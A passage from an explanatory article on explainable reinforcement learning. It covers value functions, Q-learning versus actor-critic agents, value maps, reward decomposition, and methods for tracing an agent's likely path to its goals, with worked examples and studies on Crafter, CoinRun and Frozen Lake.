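# Explaining a reinforcement learning agent's strategy by tracing value-guided paths to its goals

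## Values, policies and the question a path explanation answers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a numerical score for what happened. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Agents trained this way have outperformed human players at Go, chess and Atari video games. Many of them store what they have learned in neural networks, which are large arrays of numbers that nobody can read as a plan.

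Explainable reinforcement learning is research on making the behaviour of such agents understandable to people. Some of its methods produce path explanations, which show the sequence of states an agent is likely to pass through from a given state to a goal, often with the important intermediate states, or sub-goals, marked. A post-hoc method of this kind works on an already trained agent, using the estimates of future reward, the rule for choosing actions and the record of moves that training produced.

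### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function p(s′|s,a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s,a,s′) for that step. It is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Many trained policies always take the same action in a given state.

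Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the discounted sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. Bekkemoen's (2023) systematic review of the field, *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, lists several reasons for discounting, including that rewards further in the future are more uncertain and that the sum stays finite even if the agent never stops.

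The value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a in state s, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

Q(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) · [ r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ], summed over the possible next states s′

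V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a), summed over the actions a

The value of an action is the reward it brings on the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the states it might lead to. The value of a state is the average value of its actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. Each value therefore includes the values of later states and actions, which is why one might try to recover a route from the values.

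### A worked example

Suppose an agent starts in state A and has three options. It can take the corridor, which leads to C, then to D, then to the goal G. It can take the bridge to B, from which it reaches G with probability 0.7 and falls into a pit P with probability 0.3. Or it can leap, which lands it at D with probability 0.1 and in the pit with probability 0.9. Entering G gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. The episode ends at the terminal states G and P, so no reward can follow and both have value 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

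The values come out by working backwards from the end. From D the next step enters G and collects the reward, so V(D) = 1. From C the next step pays nothing and leads to D, so V(C) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. From B the reward comes on the next step if it comes at all, so V(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Only A offers a choice, and each of its actions pays nothing immediately:

| Action at A | Leads to | Calculation | Q |
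|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | C | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| bridge | B | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| leap | D (0.1) or P (0.9) | 0.9 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) | 0.09 |

An agent that chooses the best action takes the corridor, so V(A) = 0.81. An agent that picks among the three actions at random has V(A) = (0.81 + 0.63 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.51. The map is the same in both cases, but V depends on the policy as well as the state, so an explanation based on one policy's values does not carry over to another policy.

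D has the highest value of any state before the goal, and leaping is the only way to get there from A in one step, yet leaping is by far the worst action at A. V(D) measures how good it is to be at D. How likely an action is to get the agent there enters only through the transition probabilities inside Q.

### Which values choose the action, and which only train the policy

The agent has to estimate these values from experience, and they play quite different roles in the two main ways of doing so.

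In Q-learning the agent keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action, in a table or, for large problems, in a neural network. After each step it moves the estimate for the action it took towards a target, namely the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ], with the maximum over actions a′

Here α is a step size. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time the agent steps from D into G, its estimate for D rises to 0.5. The next time it steps from C to D, its estimate for C rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The reward at G spreads backwards one transition at a time, along the transitions the agent experiences. After training, the agent's decision rule is to take the action with the largest value in its current state. At A it compares 0.81, 0.63 and 0.09, and takes the corridor.

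An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor), which outputs action probabilities directly, and a critic, which estimates values. After each step during training, the method computes r + γV(s′) − V(s), the amount by which the step turned out better or worse than the critic's estimate. It makes the action just taken more probable if this score is positive and less probable if it is negative. If the actor still chooses at random at A and the critic is accurate, V(A) = 0.51. A step into the corridor then scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.51 = 0.30, so the corridor becomes more probable. A leap that lands on D scores +0.39 and temporarily makes leaping more probable, but nine leaps in ten end in the pit and score −0.51, so the average score for a leap is −0.42.

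After training, the actor alone chooses an actor-critic agent's actions, so deleting the critic would not change the agent's behavior. If a Q-learning agent's table has B at 0.7 and C at 0.9, those values help explain why it chooses the corridor, because it uses them to choose. If an actor-critic agent's critic has the same values, the actor might still take the bridge, since training may have stopped early or the two networks may have drifted apart. An explanation drawn from the critic would then describe a preference the agent does not act on. The critic is still evidence about the policy, because it was trained to estimate how well that policy does, but someone has to check that the two agree.

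### What a highlighted input leaves out

Much work on explaining reinforcement learning agents borrows its tools from the study of image classifiers. A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of the agent's input mattered most for the chosen action. SHAP scores each input feature's contribution using a method from game theory for dividing credit. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the area, notes that researchers have used saliency maps to trace failures to agents that focus on the wrong part of the scene. It also warns that the maps have given misleading accounts of agents' behaviour, and suggests treating them as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

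However, even a perfectly accurate saliency map would omit the agent's route and goal. Suppose the agent at A sees a picture of its surroundings, and the map highlights the mouth of the corridor. An onlooker can then see which part of the picture affected the agent's choice, but not that the corridor leads to C, that D comes after C, or that the agent is going to G. An agent trained to reach a different place through the corridor could produce the same highlight.

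Bekkemoen notes that supervised learning deals with an immediate response to each input, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to weigh short-term and long-term consequences, so explaining it requires methods that supervised learning did not need. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue that methods borrowed from supervised learning show what in the current environment drives the agent to act, but omit what the agent expects the action to achieve, even though a single outcome often results from a long chain of decisions.

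There is also a psychological argument. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Malle that around 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour appeal to intentions. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) draws on the same line of research to argue that people tend to look for explanations that mention goals, not just the features behind a single action, and that information about trajectories makes the agent easier to predict. Malle's figure describes how people explain people, however. It is a reasonable guess that they want the same kind of explanation for a warehouse robot's behaviour, but that doesn't mean the robot has intentions in the sense that a person does. The practical argument doesn't depend on psychology, because someone deciding whether to run the agent near a pit needs to know where it is going.

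### Explanations of actions, sequences and whole policies

Path explanations have no settled category in the field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts methods by what they explain: a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or a single action in a given state. Methods that show paths appear in all three categories. Topin and Veloso's abstracted policy graphs, which group similar states and show the probabilities of moving between the groups, count as explanations of a policy. A method by van der Waa and colleagues compares the consequences of the agent's policy with those of an alternative derived from a user's question, and the survey classifies it as an explanation of sequences.

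Explanations of single actions either rank the features of the current state or present the action's expected outcomes. The survey lists 54 works on features and 31 on outcomes. Only five of the 31 present the outcome as a sequence or a summary of sequences. Yau and colleagues' method is one of the five. Another, by Luss and colleagues, clusters future states into sub-goals, and an earlier method of Saulières's own reduces the possible futures to a best case, a worst case and a most probable case.

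Saulières finds just 13 works aimed at explaining sequences and concludes that this target gets the least attention of all. This count understates interest in where agents are heading, because many relevant methods are classified under other targets. The targets differ mostly in how much of the agent's behavior they cover. "Why the corridor?" is about an action, "Why did it go through C and D yesterday, and not over the bridge?" is about a sequence, and "How does it generally get to G?" is about the policy. In the example, one small map with its probabilities answers all three questions.

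### What a drawn path may represent

The survey's scheme leaves open the more troublesome question of what a drawn path is meant to describe. An arrow from A through C and D to G could be a forecast of what the agent will do. It could show the future states whose rewards went into the agent's value estimate of 0.81. Or it could be a claim about the agent's computation, that when the agent acts at A, something inside it represents C, D and G and uses them to choose.

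The forecast and the basis of the value are easy to confuse because they coincide when a well-trained agent acts in a simple world. They differ as soon as training goes slightly wrong. Suppose a Q-learning agent learns from a fixed store of past experience that contains only three crossings of the bridge, all successful. Three crossings all succeed with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34. Trained for long enough on those data, the agent will have V(B) = 1 and Q(A,bridge) = 0.9. It will take the bridge, because 0.9 is higher than the corridor's 0.81.

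A forecast made by running this agent many times would show it going to B and then, three times in ten, into the pit. Its value estimate, however, is based on crossings that all end at G. To choose a move, an agent with a table compares three stored numbers and takes the largest, without using B, G or P. A drawing of the route from A over the bridge to G therefore shows correctly where the 0.9 came from, but it is wrong as a forecast three times in ten and false as a description of how the agent chooses its move.

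Yau and colleagues show the same difference in the card game blackjack. They compare forward simulations of two agents with the future states behind each agent's action values. One agent is well trained. The other learned from a small, fixed store of past hands, and its values are based on an exaggerated expectation of going bust if it draws another card, so it stops drawing too early. Simulating that agent's future shows what will happen after it draws, but not the mistaken expectation that keeps it from drawing. Yau and colleagues attribute such mismatches between simulated and expected futures to limited data, chance in the environment, differences between the training and test environments, and systematic biases in the learning method.

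An explanation should report either the forecast or the basis of the value, depending on who is asking. A safety officer who wants to know whether the robot will end up in the pit needs the forecast. An engineer who wants to know why the robot prefers the bridge needs the basis of the value. A forecast could mislead her, because it would show the agent choosing a route that regularly fails without showing why the route looked good.

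The two also call for different evidence. A forecast can be tested with rollouts, which run the policy forward to see where it goes. The basis of a value is harder to establish because the value is a single number. A value of 0.81 could come from a guaranteed reward on the third step or from an 81% chance of a reward on the very next step. Yau and colleagues prove that values alone cannot, in general, determine which future produced them. They also state that they do not try to explain the internal computations that produce a Q-value.

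Testing a claim about those computations requires examining the network's internal activity. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes two of the main techniques. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept, such as "the agent will pass through D", from that activity. If such a simple classifier succeeds, the network probably already represented the information. Activation patching replaces part of the activity with activity from a different input and records whether the chosen action changes, which can show that a representation affects what the agent does. Researchers have reported signs that some chess-playing networks represent future states and use them to choose moves, but a path drawn from values and transitions, however accurate, is not evidence that an agent's network does either.

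## Reading goals and progress from learned values

The most direct way to look for a trained agent's goals is to plot its value function V and see where the high values lie. A value map shows V at many states, usually as a colour at each state's position. In a grid world, where each state is a square the agent can stand on, the map is a coloured grid. *RLLBC-Lib* (2026), a teaching library for reinforcement learning, plots action values on such a grid, with a rounded number and a colour for each action in each square. Students can repeat the plot during training to watch the values change.

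Larger problems have too many states to plot. *Why?* (2021) describes PolicyExplainer, a visual tool for continuous state spaces that shows only the states scoring highest on a measure of importance, each with a coloured label for its value. In an Atari game, a state is a screen image, which has no natural position on a plot. Saulières describes work that positions these states with t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar states close together. Distance on such a map measures similarity, not the number of moves between two states, so the agent may not be able to move directly from a dark, low-value patch to a bright, high-value one beside it.

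A value map can also show the values of the policy that collected the data instead of the optimal values. Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022), in *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience*, recorded 20,000 episodes of a fixed, mediocre policy crossing a 6×6 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Q-learning on those recordings recovered the optimal values when the action labels were correct. When every move had the same label, the algorithm had no alternatives to compare and recovered the mediocre policy's values instead. Arrows drawn from each square to its highest-valued neighbour then no longer traced a good route. Chang and colleagues also warn that the estimates are accurate only for states in the recorded data, so a map that colours every square may be misleading for squares the data never covered.

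### Peaks, slopes and sharp drops

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define peaks by comparing each state with the states the agent has reached from it in one step. A state is a local maximum if its value is at least as high as all of theirs, and a local minimum if its value is no higher than any of theirs. They suggest that maxima may mark favourable situations or acquired preferences, and that minima mark adverse situations, which almost any action would improve.

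In the running example, D is a maximum, as one would hope, because its value is 1 and the only state after it is G, with value 0. But B is also a maximum, because G and the pit both have value 0, even though the agent never chooses the bridge. And C is a minimum, because its only successor, D, has a higher value, even though C is a safe state on the agent's best route. The definition works better where the agent can step back as well as forward, as it usually can in Frogger, the road-crossing game that Sequeira and Gervasio used. They say that more experiments are needed to characterize all the situations in which maxima and minima occur.

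In the example, the goal has a value of 0, so it gets the same colour as the pit rather than a bright one. The peak marks the last state before a reward, and the reader has to look at the rewards to find out what the agent gets there.

A rise in value along a path is better evidence of progress. With a discount of 0.9, deterministic moves and no reward along the way, value rises by about 11% with each step towards the goal. But the move with the largest rise in value is not always the best one, as the leap from A to D illustrates. Arrows to the highest-valued neighbour show the right route when every move is deterministic and gives the same reward. Otherwise the reader needs Q, the expected return from each action in a given state.

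A sharp drop in value may mean that the agent has fallen into danger, or just that it has collected the reward that made the previous state valuable. A missing drop can also be a sign that the values are wrong. On a maze map, two squares on either side of a wall may be many steps apart, so their values should differ sharply. *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev, 2018) describes networks trained to estimate values from one position in a random maze to every possible goal. One design hadn't learned the maze, and produced a smooth gradient that faded with distance from the agent and ran straight through the walls. After a million training iterations, the best design gave the correct first move for 99% of the pairs of positions and goals.

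### From a value to a number of steps

Under strict conditions, a value can be converted into a distance. Suppose the agent's only reward is a 1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode, and every action has one certain result. An agent n steps from the goal receives n − 1 rewards of 0 and then a 1, which the discount has reduced n − 1 times. So

V = γⁿ⁻¹

Taking logarithms gives ln V = (n − 1) ln γ, and therefore

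n = 1 + ln V / ln γ

Pardo and colleagues use the same relation in their mazes, where a value of 1 means that the agent can reach the goal on the next step and 0 means that it can't reach the goal at all. Applied to the running example, the formula gives:

| State | V | Steps according to the formula | Actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | one certain step |
| C | 0.9 | 2 | two certain steps |
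| A | 0.81 | 3 | three certain steps |
| B | 0.7 | 4.4 | one step, with a 30% chance of the pit |

B is one step from the goal, but the formula places it further away than A. From B, the agent will either reach G on its next move or never reach it. B's value is below 1 solely because of the pit, which the formula can only count as extra distance.

*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009), a paper in control theory, explains why distance and risk can stand in for each other. It reinterprets the discount factor as a random stopping time. With γ = 0.9, it is as if a lottery had a 10% chance of ending the episode after each step. The value of a state is then the probability of reaching the target before either the lottery or a disaster intervenes. From A, the agent must survive two draws of the lottery along the corridor, so its chance is 0.9² = 0.81. From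 B, it faces no draws but has a 30% chance of falling into the pit, so its chance is 0.7. The pit lowers the value as much as 3.4 additional steps would. A value therefore mixes distance with risk, and a reader cannot separate them from the number 0.7 alone.

Randomness distorts the step count even when the agent cannot fail. Suppose an agent reaches its goal in 1 step half the time and in 21 steps otherwise. The average is 11 steps, but the value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.56, which the formula converts into 6.5 steps because discounting gives the long route so little weight. Someone who wants the average has to define and learn it separately. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) does this with a version of Q that counts steps, in a derivation that assumes the agent eventually reaches every goal. That assumption fails at B, where the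 expected number of steps is infinite.

Small errors in V also matter more the further away the goal is. At 3 steps, an error of 0.01 changes the step count by about a tenth of a step. At 30 steps the true value is only 0.047, so the same error changes the count by about two steps, and at 50 steps the error is larger than the value. Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev (2018), in *Goal-oriented Trajectories for Efficient Exploration*, acknowledge that such estimates can become "quite unreliable after several time steps". In their Super Mario experiments, they picked goals that seemed 15 to 30 steps away and gave the agent 50% more time to reach them, to allow for random moves.

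Most tasks don't meet the conditions. For example, Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger agent received 5,000 for each frog it brought home, −200 for a death and −1 for every time step. It could bring home many frogs in a game, so no single distance can be recovered from the sum of these rewards.

### How much a decision matters

A state can have a high value even when the agent has nothing to decide there. In the example, D has the highest value but offers only one action. To find the states where the choice matters, researchers look at the gap between action values in a state, though they disagree about which gap to use.

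*From Actions to Words* (2025) describes HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that assembles short clips of an agent's behaviour around its most important states. HIGHLIGHTS scores a state by the best action value minus the worst:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a), over the actions a

At A this gives 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) subtracts the second-best value instead, which gives 0.81 − 0.63 = 0.18. PolicyExplainer marks a state as critical if the best action does much better than a random one, and at A that difference is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. The score of 0.72 is high because leaping would be terrible, so a safety officer worried about a malfunction might prefer that measure. Someone asking why the agent rejected a reasonable alternative needs the comparison with the second-best action, which gives a modest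 0.18 because the bridge isn't much worse than the corridor.

A state with a large gap can still be uninformative. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computed the best-minus-worst score in a small version of Pacman. When the task was to eat, the top-scoring states had Pacman directly beside the food. Whether Pacman eats it or moves away makes a big difference to the value, but the right move is already obvious to a player.

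Discounting alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a wrong move adds two steps to the agent's route, one away from the goal and one back. At n steps from the goal the gap is γⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ⁺¹. With γ = 0.9, this is 0.19 when the goal is one step away and 0.07 when it is ten steps away. Because the same mistake produces a larger gap near the reward, a list of the largest gaps will tend to contain moves from the end of a route rather than the early turning that determined it.

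A reader also can't tell from a gap why one action is better. The corridor would beat the bridge by the same 0.18 if the bridge were perfectly safe but took 5.4 steps.

### Reward components as sub-goals

One remedy is to split the reward into named components and estimate a value for each. Since an expected total is the sum of the expected parts, Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a), summed over the components c. To see what this adds, suppose that falling into the pit now costs 1, and keep that penalty separate from the reward at G:

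| Action at A | Goal component | Pit component | Total Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| bridge | 0.63 | −0.27 | 0.36 |
| leap | 0.09 | −0.90 | −0.81 |

A long, safe route worth 0.63 would have 0 in the pit column. The bridge has −0.27 there, so the reader can now tell the two routes apart.

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) uses reward components to name an agent's next sub-goal. The agent plays a clone of Super Mario Bros. and has separate reward components for events such as killing an enemy or making progress to the right. When a user asks about an action, the system simulates the next two seconds of play and totals the reward from each component. It reports the component with the largest total as the sub-goal, in a sentence such as "my plan is taking action RunRight to achieve goal Make Progress in X". The sub-goal therefore comes from this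 simulation, not from the learned value function, and cannot reflect anything more than two seconds ahead. The system also uses the simulation to find the second-best action for comparison.

Thirteen people without expertise in reinforcement learning used the system to repair an agent that failed at three points in a level. Twelve got it to finish the level, and eight made all the changes they wanted. This is encouraging for the system as a whole, which also let users specify a better action and retrain the agent, but the study didn't test whether the named sub-goals were right.

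The largest component does not always decide the agent's choice. If running and jumping would both bring the same large reward for progress, but only jumping kills an enemy, the agent jumps because of the enemy, even though progress contributes more to the value. Components also cover only what the designer chose to reward. C and D carry no reward, so no component identifies them, although every trip down the corridor passes through both. In this method, a "sub-goal" is a kind of reward the agent is about to collect. Finding the intermediate states requires other methods.

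Within those limits, examining reward components can correct a plausible guess about what an agent is pursuing. In the Pacman experiments in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, eating a ghost earned between 20 and 160 points, and eating a normal pill earned the smallest reward. Yet an agent trained without extra weight on any component concentrated heavily on the pills. Someone who looked only at the list of rewards would have expected it to hunt ghosts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports that an agent playing a strategy game had learned components that exaggerated the penalty for attacking its own side. The paper calls this "paranoia" and treats it as a kind of bug in the value estimates, one that a single Q-value would have hidden.

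### Editing a state to see what moves the value

An investigator can use components only if the designer split the reward beforehand. With an ordinary critic, the investigator can instead alter one thing in a state and see whether the prediction changes. In October 2026, Naderi, Akherati and Chen did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* with an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and mining a diamond, and many of them depend on earlier ones. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes.

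The researchers trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method, and examined a version saved after 10 billion steps. They recorded 10,000 episodes and took states from them. In each state, they edited selected entries in the agent's observation and left everything else fixed. Before each test, they wrote down how the critic should rank the edited versions if it had learned the relevant rule. The test's result is the percentage of cases in which the critic ranked them that way.

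Naderi and colleagues noticed that the critic's predictions were high at the start of an episode and fell almost to zero as the agent collected achievements, although the agent had no memory of what it had done. They suspected that the critic was using the inventory, the items the agent carries, as a record of progress. To test this, they took one observation a fifth of the way through each episode and another four-fifths of the way through, and swapped the inventories. In 89.06% of the 10,000 pairs, the predicted value was lower with the late inventory than with the early one for both observations. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, this would happen in 25% of pairs.

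Rising value usually means progress, as in the corridor, where value rises as the agent gets closer to its one reward. In Crafter, value falls as the agent succeeds, because each achievement is rewarded only once and fewer remain. Someone who took falling values as a sign of trouble would therefore mistake progress for failure through most of a good episode.

In 69.0% of the recorded episodes, the agent ended up in lava, which ends the episode without a penalty. Staying alive could lower its total discounted reward, since losing a health point subtracts 0.1 immediately and regaining it adds 0.1 only later. In 71.84% of the states just before the agent entered lava, the critic's prediction was negative, which pointed to an unintended incentive to end the episode early. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it did not end its episodes this way and did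 better at the two hardest achievements.

Other edits tested combinations of conditions. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so the researchers took states from just before the agent's first diamond and made four versions of each, with the diamond and the pickaxe each either present or absent. The critic valued the version with both above the other three in 95.61% of 3,483 states. For iron and a stone pickaxe, it did so in 87.67% of states. It also valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.31% of cases. In 82.25% of cases, visible water raised the critic's prediction most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health, and a similar test with food gave 83.24%.

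Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit "world model". They mean that learning to predict reward has made its predictions sensitive to how the game works, although no one trained it to predict the game. The phrase often means something stronger, a component that predicts the next state from a state and an action, whereas the Crafter critic outputs one number. The diamond test rules out a critic that responds to diamonds regardless of the pickaxe. But a critic would also pass if it had learned only that a diamond together with an iron pickaxe usually comes just before a reward, without representing what mining does. The results don't show that the critic could produce the states the agent would pass through to reach a distant diamond.

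The tests also have narrower limits. Naderi and colleagues point out that the agent was already facing the diamond in the diamond test, so the result concerns immediate collection and not whether the agent could reach a distant diamond. They replaced the missing diamond with stone, which the agent can also mine. Some edits may have created states unlike any in training, where a critic's estimates are less reliable. They also trained the main agent with a single random seed, and another training run might produce a critic that values states differently. For stone, which is common, the inventory effect was stronger. The critic typically gave a lower value to a state with stone and the wood pickaxe needed to mine it than to the same state without the pickaxe. All of these results concern the critic and don't establish whether the policy is consistent with it.

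In 2020, researchers tried to explain a critic's predictions by examining the network's internal workings. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game where it must dodge enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The coin was the only reward, so the critic's value estimated the discounted chance of finishing the level. The researchers used an attribution method, which divides a network's output among the parts of the network that contributed to it. They then grouped the contributions by the kind of object that triggered them, which let them show which visible objects raised or lowered the value in any frame of the game.

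Attribution exposed errors in the value estimates. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network's coin detector had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. The researchers also confirmed that the buzzsaw detector affected what the agent did. When they edited the network's weights to remove the detector's influence, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies hardly changed. The Crafter study has no equivalent check that the policy depends on the rules its critic seems to follow. However, its edits do test whether a diamond is worth something only if the agent has the right pickaxe, which attribution doesn't show directly because it gives each object a separate share of the credit.

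The 2020 work also shows that smooth progress curves can be misleading. When the researchers trained an agent on only 100 levels, its value rose steadily until it reached the coin, as the steps-to-goal formula would predict. But irrelevant background objects produced the rise, and the researchers suspected that the network had memorized how long was left in each level. Agents trained this way completed more than 99.9% of their training levels but less than 65% of new ones.

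## Tracing a path from a state to a goal

A state's value is an estimate of the reward to expect from that state, but it doesn't show which state comes next. Tracing a path also requires transitions, which can come from a simulator, a learned model or a log of the agent's past moves. The procedures below differ in where they get these transitions and in how they choose one path from the many the agent might take.

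### Running the policy forward

The most direct procedure is a rollout, which needs the trained policy, a starting state and a transition model p(s′|s,a). It repeatedly takes the policy's action and samples the next state from the model, for a set number of steps. It uses the value function only if the policy does.

When the agent always takes the corridor, every rollout from A follows the path A, C, D, G. When an agent takes the bridge, some rollouts end at G and others in the pit, so a single run may mislead. A hundred runs would put the pit's share at 30%, give or take about five points, but would still have a 37% chance of missing an outcome with a 1% chance per run.

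A raw rollout is a list of states, which may mean little to the person asking. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) turn the rollout into sentences. In their example, an agent crosses a grid world from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, past traps, a forest and a monster. The agent's states are coordinates and flags for what lies in the adjacent squares. The method adds a set of classifiers that translate each state into concepts, such as being next to a wall. A second translator predicts the outcomes of an action, such as reaching the goal or falling into a trap, and the developer marks each outcome as good or bad.

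The procedure then simulates n steps, keeping the most probable transition at each step, translates the result and fills in a template. The explanation describes which action the agent will mostly take over those n steps, which situations it will encounter, and which good and bad outcomes will follow. The developer has to choose all the concepts beforehand, so the explanation cannot include a danger that the developer left out.

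Without a simulator, a separate model has to learn the transitions, and its errors accumulate along the path. If it predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will predict a whole 20-step path correctly only about 36% of the time.

### Simulating the route the user had in mind

People who ask why the agent took one route often have another in mind. In the grid world, a user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, when it could go right until it hits a wall and then up. Van der Waa and colleagues answer by building a second policy, the foil, that tries to do what the user suggested. They add a bonus to the learned action values:

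Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)

Here Q_t holds the agent's learned values and Q_I rewards the actions named in the question. The foil policy picks actions from Q_f the same way the agent picks them from Q_t. The foil takes the bridge at A only if the bonus exceeds 0.81 − 0.63 = 0.18.

The bonus fades with distance from the state the user asked about. Its weight is exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. At d = 3σ the weight is about 0.0001, so the foil has returned to the learned policy by then. The simulation should therefore run for at least 3σ steps. Returning to the learned policy lets the foil respond sensibly to whatever follows the suggested move, which replaying a fixed list of actions would not allow.

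However, the printed formula for the bonus multiplies the weight by the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards. At A, neither the corridor nor the bridge gives an immediate reward, so the bonus would be zero and the foil would still take the corridor. To meet the condition that van der Waa and colleagues set, the bonus has to make up the difference between the two actions' values.

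The method then simulates both policies and compares the concepts and outcomes on their paths. It can report what appears only on the agent's path, or everything that appears on just one of the two paths. In the running example, the explanation would be that the agent passes through C and D, the foil passes through B, and both reach the goal G. The foil's route over the bridge is one step shorter. The pit is the only reason to avoid the bridge, but the comparison omits it because the most probable transition from B leads to G.

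As a remedy, Van der Waa and colleagues mention keeping a Markov chain (all the possible transitions with their probabilities) instead of a single trajectory. They warn that simulating several policies at once may require a lot of computation in large state spaces, and leave trials on complex problems to future work.

### Best, worst and most probable futures

Showing the best and worst futures can also reveal the pit. Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, describe three futures of fixed length from a given state: the most probable one, the one that ends with the highest reward and the one that ends with the lowest. For an agent that takes the bridge, the most probable and best futures both end at G, and the worst ends in the pit.

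Searching every possible future for the best, worst and most probable cases is too slow. The method instead approximates the best and worst cases by using reinforcement learning a second time. It keeps the agent's policy fixed and trains another policy to choose the environment's transitions, such as which way the agent slips on ice. Training this second policy on the agent's reward produces a favourable environment, while training it on roughly the opposite reward produces a hostile one. The method then runs the agent in each environment. For the most probable case, it follows the most likely transition at every step.

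Saulières and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes. The agent moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and slips to either side otherwise. They compared each five-step scenario with 10,000 random rollouts from the same state. Few rollouts reach the goal in five steps, so they scored a scenario by its last reward plus a fraction of the highest Q-value in its last state. On a 4×4 map, from all seven states tested, no random rollout beat the favourable scenario or did worse than the hostile one. On an 8×8 map, averaged over 20 states, the favourable scenario did at least as well as 82% of the rollouts and the hostile one did at least as badly as 83%. The weaker results came from parts of the map that the agent had seldom visited, where the second policy had little experience to learn from.

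They also used a neural network to train four drones to cover as much of a windy 10×10 grid as possible without hitting trees or each other. Over 30 starting configurations, the two figures were 92% and 94%. In one, the hostile wind crashed two drones within six steps. The hostile environment's failures are also informative. On a 7×7 ice map with a safe route, the second policy learned nothing because no sequence of slips could push the agent into a hole.

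The most probable scenario is the weakest of the three. In the drone task, the wind is most likely to blow to the right, with probability 0.4, so the scenario has it blowing to the right at every step. For a drone that moves six times, this happens in about one run in 250. Saulières and colleagues score the scenario by how close its reward comes to the average reward of the random rollouts, not by how likely it is, so a sequence of events that almost never occurs can still score well.

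Following the most likely transition at each step may not find the most probable path. Suppose the first step leads to L with probability 0.4, to M with 0.3 and to N with 0.3. From L the agent moves to one of ten states with equal probability, and from M it always moves to the same state. The procedure picks L and ends with a path of probability 0.04, although the path through M has probability 0.3. Van der Waa and colleagues use this procedure to build what they call the most probable trajectory. Saulières and colleagues explicitly treat the procedure as an approximation.

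### Asking for a simulated future in words

Both methods leave the user to set up the simulation. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) add a large language model as an interface. Their agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and it has to keep the two lower tanks at set levels. A user types a question, and the language model selects an explanation tool, runs it and describes the plots. For questions about expected outcomes, the tool simulates the policy forward, following van der Waa and colleagues. It then splits the rewards by time step and by component, such as the error in each tank's level. In one case, the plots showed the agent first correcting the level of one lower tank and then reducing the errors in both.

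Kim and colleagues present this as a decomposition of Q, the agent's expected return. Strictly, it decomposes the return the simulator produces, so the plots show a forecast and don't necessarily show what the agent's value estimate is based on. An investigator can check whether the two differ by comparing the critic's Q with the average discounted reward over many rollouts.

The system also simulates alternatives, and it accepts vaguer requests than a named action. A user can hold a pump at a chosen voltage for 200 seconds, ask for more "conservative" control, or propose a different controller. For conservative control, the system smooths the original run's voltages:

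new voltage = last new voltage + α · (original voltage − last new voltage)

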